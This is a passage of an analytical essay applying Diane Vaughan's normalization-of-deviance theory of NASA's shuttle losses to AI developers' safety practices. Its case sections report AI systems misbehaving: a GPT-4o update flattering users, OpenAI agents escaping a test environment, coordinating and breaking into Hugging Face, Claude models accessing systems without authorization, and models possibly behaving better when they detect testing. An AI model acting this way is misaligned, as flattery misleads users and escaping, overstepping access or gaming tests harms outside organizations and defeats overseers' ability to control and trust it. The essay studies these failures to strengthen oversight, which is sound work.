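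Willison described deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards and getting away with it. This is looser than Vaughan's meaning, since she found that NASA's engineers had followed their protocols. Companies that sell AI agents had few established protocols of their own, but they had departed from the standards of ordinary computer security. Shostack (2026) made this comparison in *Secure By Design roundup*, where he praised Rehberger's essay and wrote that people were coming to accept defenses for AI that would be shocking in any other context.

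### Three accidents and four mechanisms

In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues published the most detailed use of Vaughan's theory, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argued that an AI developer can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward disaster, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves. They looked for the same mechanisms in three accidents, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly.

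They use Challenger to illustrate production pressure and false assurance from prior success, which means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. They use Three Mile Island to illustrate structural secrecy. In March 1979, a relief valve there stuck open and part of the reactor's core melted. For years the operators had handled small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them. On the day of the accident, contradictory instrument readings kept them from understanding what was happening inside the reactor.

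The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and made it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Barkett and colleagues use this case to show how independent oversight eroded. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

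Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at work among AI developers and propose remedies for each.

| Mechanism | In AI development | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies compete with each other, and the United States with China, so safety work looks like delay | Safety staff who answer to people outside the release schedule and can stop a release |
| False assurance from prior success | Developers take good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety | New evidence for each generation of models; "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine a failure and trace the decisions that could lead to it |
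| Structural secrecy | Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart, and testers may record a danger without any power to change the decision | Written replies to objections; safety findings reported outside the company; anonymous incident reports; research into how models work inside |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Outside evaluators with separate funding and guaranteed access, who publish their results |

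Two of these proposals are modeled on American aviation safety. One is a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The other is a no-fault system for staff to report problems anonymously.

When developers release a model in stages, Barkett and colleagues would also require positive evidence of safety before each stage and give the power to stop the rollout to people who do not also have the power to release the model. If a company instead widens access by default and stops only when someone shows a failure, the burden of proof falls on the people who are worried.

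### How far this is Vaughan's Challenger

Barkett and colleagues agree with Vaughan that NASA's managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. But they write that the schedule had "progressively reversed" the burden of proof. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* instead describes a reversal of normal practice the night before the launch, when engineers were asked to prove that it was dangerous. In earlier years, NASA asked for evidence of safety before every launch, and its engineers supplied it by calculating safety margins.

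A rule that requires positive evidence of safety before each AI release would be much like NASA's readiness reviews, in which managers kept approving flights despite O-ring damage on earlier ones. The rule would help only if people with no stake in the release date decided how much evidence was enough, and if they could not keep lowering the standard.

Barkett and colleagues also treat weak oversight as a separate mechanism, in which a regulator and an industry slowly grow too friendly. Vaughan treats NASA's weak oversight as part of structural secrecy. The agency's internal safety staff had no independent money or authority to run tests that might have challenged the engineers. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely, and both groups relied on the engineers to tell them what was serious. Independent AI evaluators could be in the same position if they saw only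 what a developer chose to show them.

The other two accidents fit Vaughan's theory less closely. The operators at Three Mile Island had drifted away from their written procedures, while NASA's engineers had mostly followed theirs. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which is closer to Perrow's explanation of Challenger than to Vaughan's. All three cases seem to involve a drift toward danger, which can happen with or without anyone's knowledge.

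### What the rules already ask for

Existing rules contain parts of these remedies. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to promote a healthy "risk culture". Signs of one include leaders who explain the safety framework to their staff, employees who can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. The code also describes a senior executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development, which is close to the separation Barkett and colleagues want.

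Under the code, signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, they cannot find qualified ones. But the developer appoints the evaluators. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the people responsible for the boosters at NASA decided how much erosion was acceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with dissent. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to act on it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Leon Ray's memos about the booster joint apparently went unanswered in the late 1970s, and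 a rule like this would at least have required a response. The law does not require outside audits.

Whistleblower protection can help only people who already believe something is wrong. It might have helped Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling in the second half of 1985. It would have done much less in the years when nearly everyone working on the boosters accepted the erosion, or during the two decades when hardly anyone at NASA objected to the foam.

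### The missing second accident

None of these writers draws on Columbia, so they leave out what happened when NASA tried to reform after Challenger. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss Columbia in their section on organizations, Barkett and colleagues never mention it, and Willison refers only to Challenger in his commentary.

After 1986, NASA adopted early versions of several remedies that writers now recommend to AI developers. According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, the agency let engineers take part in every level of the readiness reviews, where they had previously attended only the lower ones. It began recording all anomalies to track trends, and it included an astronaut in the final launch decision. It also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and to put safety ahead of the schedule.

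Many of these changes were good, but later decisions in Washington undid some of them. As budgets shrank, a new Administrator, Daniel Goldin, promoted smaller programs under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". NASA later cut the safety staff it had added after the accident, and a growing number of safe flights made the cuts look reasonable.

Vaughan's explanation is that the Rogers Commission had told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, although the White House and Congress controlled those resources. The remedies Barkett and colleagues propose have a similar weakness, because most shield safety staff from production pressure without reducing it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce it, including common safety rules and international agreements, but they raise these in their discussion of AI races, not as a lesson from the shuttle.

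Barkett and colleagues call teaching AI developers about the normalization of deviance a precondition for their other remedies. Columbia is also relevant to this advice because Vaughan had published her book on the subject seven years before the shuttle was lost, and some people at NASA knew the book and disliked it. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA luncheon after the second investigation, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

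Columbia would have supported Hendrycks and colleagues' claim about competition better than Challenger did. After Challenger, the US government largely withdrew the shuttle from the commercial launch market, so by 2003 NASA was no longer competing with Ariane for satellite customers. NASA still had a deadline to meet for the space station, and it kept flying after the foam loss of October 2002.

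## Do AI developers show the same pattern, and where does the comparison fail?

No AI developer has yet had an accident like the loss of a shuttle, and no commission has examined a developer's files the way investigators examined NASA's. The evidence comes mostly from what companies have published about their own mistakes and what they have let outside evaluators see. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show parts of the pattern. Except where a source is cited, the parallels with the shuttle are the author's own.

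### The testers who thought the model felt off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

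A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained why the company had released the update. OpenAI had run automated tests, tried the update on a small number of users, and asked experienced staff to talk to the model in "vibe checks". The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company relied on the users' response and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

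Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, when he could say only that cold was "away from goodness". In both cases experienced people were uneasy but had no number to offer, and decision-makers relied instead on measurements that did not cover the danger. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable, and then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. The user trial was therefore likely to share the fault it needed to catch, much as every level of NASA's readiness review relied on the same engineers' analysis.

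But Thiokol's engineers had named the part they feared would fail and recommended against launching. OpenAI does not say that its testers did either, or that it had accepted a little more flattery with each update. The case looks more like trust in the wrong measurements than the normalization of deviance. OpenAI could also undo its mistake by withdrawing the update, which took about a day to complete.

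Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, pointing out that odd behavior is common in new models, that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. A company that stopped for every vague doubt might release very little. OpenAI nevertheless promised to block releases based on such judgments even when the numbers look good, a rule that would have given Boisjoly a much better chance of stopping the Challenger launch in 1986.

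### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, work at its offices for six days to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

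OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as OpenAI set out in a technical report that August.

| 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
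| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | The next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

On 17 July, before it knew that its own agents were responsible, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. A summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have".

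This resembles what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. The people who had to decide in July whether testing could resume did not learn what one team had seen in May, just as the shuttle's managers in Houston never learned of the launch constraint on the booster joint. OpenAI also repaired the visible damage before it understood the cause. NASA had done the same in 1983, when it treated the first known loss of ramp foam as resolved after technicians repaired the tiles.

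The whole sequence took about two months, however, while NASA accepted O-ring damage for more than four years and foam damage for two decades. OpenAI describes one piece of advice to let an evaluation continue, but it does not describe a series of formal reviews that each accepted more than the last. Its staff seem to have failed to recognize the danger, whereas NASA repeatedly studied the damage and approved it. The agents also found a new way out after OpenAI had closed the old ones. Because agents can search for ways around a fix and foam cannot, a repaired fault is weaker evidence of safety with AI agents than it was with the shuttle.

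The history of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the company's response, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. METR has since called for independent investigations to find the root causes of such behavior and check whether a developer's planned fixes would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

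OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and drew up clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They therefore have to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June an evaluation continued because nobody thought stopping was necessary.

Anthropic had also missed warnings. In July it searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering records for METR. NASA had likewise overlooked two losses of ramp foam until the Columbia investigators had the agency search its old film.

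### A failure of security?

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat these incidents mainly as a security problem. They think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. They would hold companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They also expect further work on control to help more than further work on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended.

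On this reading, the shuttle comparison may be more elaborate than necessary, since a company can neglect basic precautions without years of drift. But OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and ran it on much of its training and internal coding work but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Explaining why a company leaves a precaution unused requires looking at the organization, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

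They also find some reassurance in the incidents, because the agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. One investigator of the attack was less hopeful, and the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In the shuttle program, early warnings came for years and did little good. But people at NASA and its contractors judged those warnings, whereas Hugging Face had its own reasons to make the break-in public.

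### Who had to prove what at Anthropic?

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. NASA made a similar inference from its safe flights, but Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including direct assessments of the new models.

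In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

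Anthropic accepts the burden of proof in one sense, because it has to present a case for safety, as NASA's contractors did before every flight. The difficulty for both organizations is who decides whether that case is good enough. METR could not stop Anthropic from using or selling a model, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, although it removed nothing from it. METR had also raised an earlier objection in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

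METR had much more access for its next assessment. It again agreed that the risk was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

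This case differs from NASA's in two ways. The public learned of the doubts about the O-rings only after Challenger was lost, whereas METR published its criticism while the models were in use. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. An organization that treated each month without an incident as evidence of safety would probably have left the rating unchanged or lowered it.

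### How far the comparison can go

Investigators can usually reconstruct this kind of drift only after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that the three accidents they discuss cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. But the more common the signs of drift are, the less they predict. If one organization in ten is heading for disaster, and the signs appear in 90 percent of those organizations and 80 percent of the rest, finding them raises an organization's estimated risk only from 10 percent to about 11. The shuttle cases are therefore more useful for showing an AI developer where to look for problems than for predicting whether it will have a disaster.

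Deviance also requires a standard, and AI development has few settled ones. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because whatever companies commonly do becomes the standard. But the companies do have some standards of their own. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery before the GPT-4o update, and its agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and, in many of the tests, from the internet. People could have recognized the departures from both standards at the time.

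An AI model's dispositions are much harder to measure than the erosion of an O-ring, which NASA's engineers could measure in thousandths of an inch. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. This makes false reassurance easier, but it also makes drift harder to prove. Even precise measurements did not save Challenger, because NASA used them to calculate safety margins that meant little.

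Unlike an O-ring, a model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's August Risk Report listed as a limitation that its models might be aware of being tested more often than the company believed. How that awareness affects their behavior is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, in tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

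NASA could have learned more about cold launches by testing the joint at lower temperatures, but a developer whose model recognizes tests cannot be sure that more tests will help. The main problem in the Hugging Face case was different. The agents left plenty of evidence, but OpenAI was not running the monitors that would have caught it.

Competition also limits the comparison. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, and nobody else could fly one in the meantime. If one AI developer stopped for that long, its rivals could release similar models. But the delays at issue in these cases were much shorter. Holding back a chatbot update or stopping an evaluation for a few weeks would have done OpenAI little harm. Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so competition does not rule out all restraint.

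AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA discussed its O-rings. Barkett and colleagues accept this, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, a claim they admit is hard to verify. After the Hugging Face break-in, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Expecting an incident could make people more careful, or it could make the incident less alarming when it happens, as with foam damage at NASA.

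### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to look for drift before a disaster. Researchers would collect the versions of each developer's safety framework and compare the changes with the dates of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If a company is learning, its revisions would follow new evidence about safety and would clarify or strengthen the thresholds at which it takes precautions. If it is drifting, its revisions would follow competitive events, its language would grow more permissive, and provisions that let it adjust to competitors would become more entrenched.

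OpenAI adopted stricter rules after the Hugging Face incident, a safety failure, and this would count as learning. But NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger and then let some of them weaken, so it would take years to tell whether OpenAI's rules stay strict.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, is a harder case. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that it dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also defended the company's wider strategy of raising industry standards by example, arguing that this works much better if Anthropic is among the leaders. As evidence of good faith,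 he pointed to costly decisions such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate.

If Calvin's description is right, the revision was more permissive, which is consistent with drift. Amodei's defense, as Mowshowitz summarized it, relies on the need for flexibility, not on evidence that the danger had shrunk. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment higher than before. But a single revision cannot establish a trend. Safety evidence and competitors' releases also arrive so often that almost any change will come soon after some of each.

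The timing part of the test would also have given the wrong result for NASA. Its engineers relaxed their standard for the O-rings after studying new damage, so each change followed new safety evidence, but they drew the wrong conclusion from that evidence. A better test would be whether the new evidence gave good reason to think the danger was smaller.

Another difference is that NASA's managers came to believe that eroded O-rings were safe to fly, whereas Amodei still describes the dangers of AI as grave and has called for the industry to slow down. If competition led Anthropic to drop its commitment, the company did so knowingly, which is closer to Charles Perrow's account of the Challenger launch than to Vaughan's.
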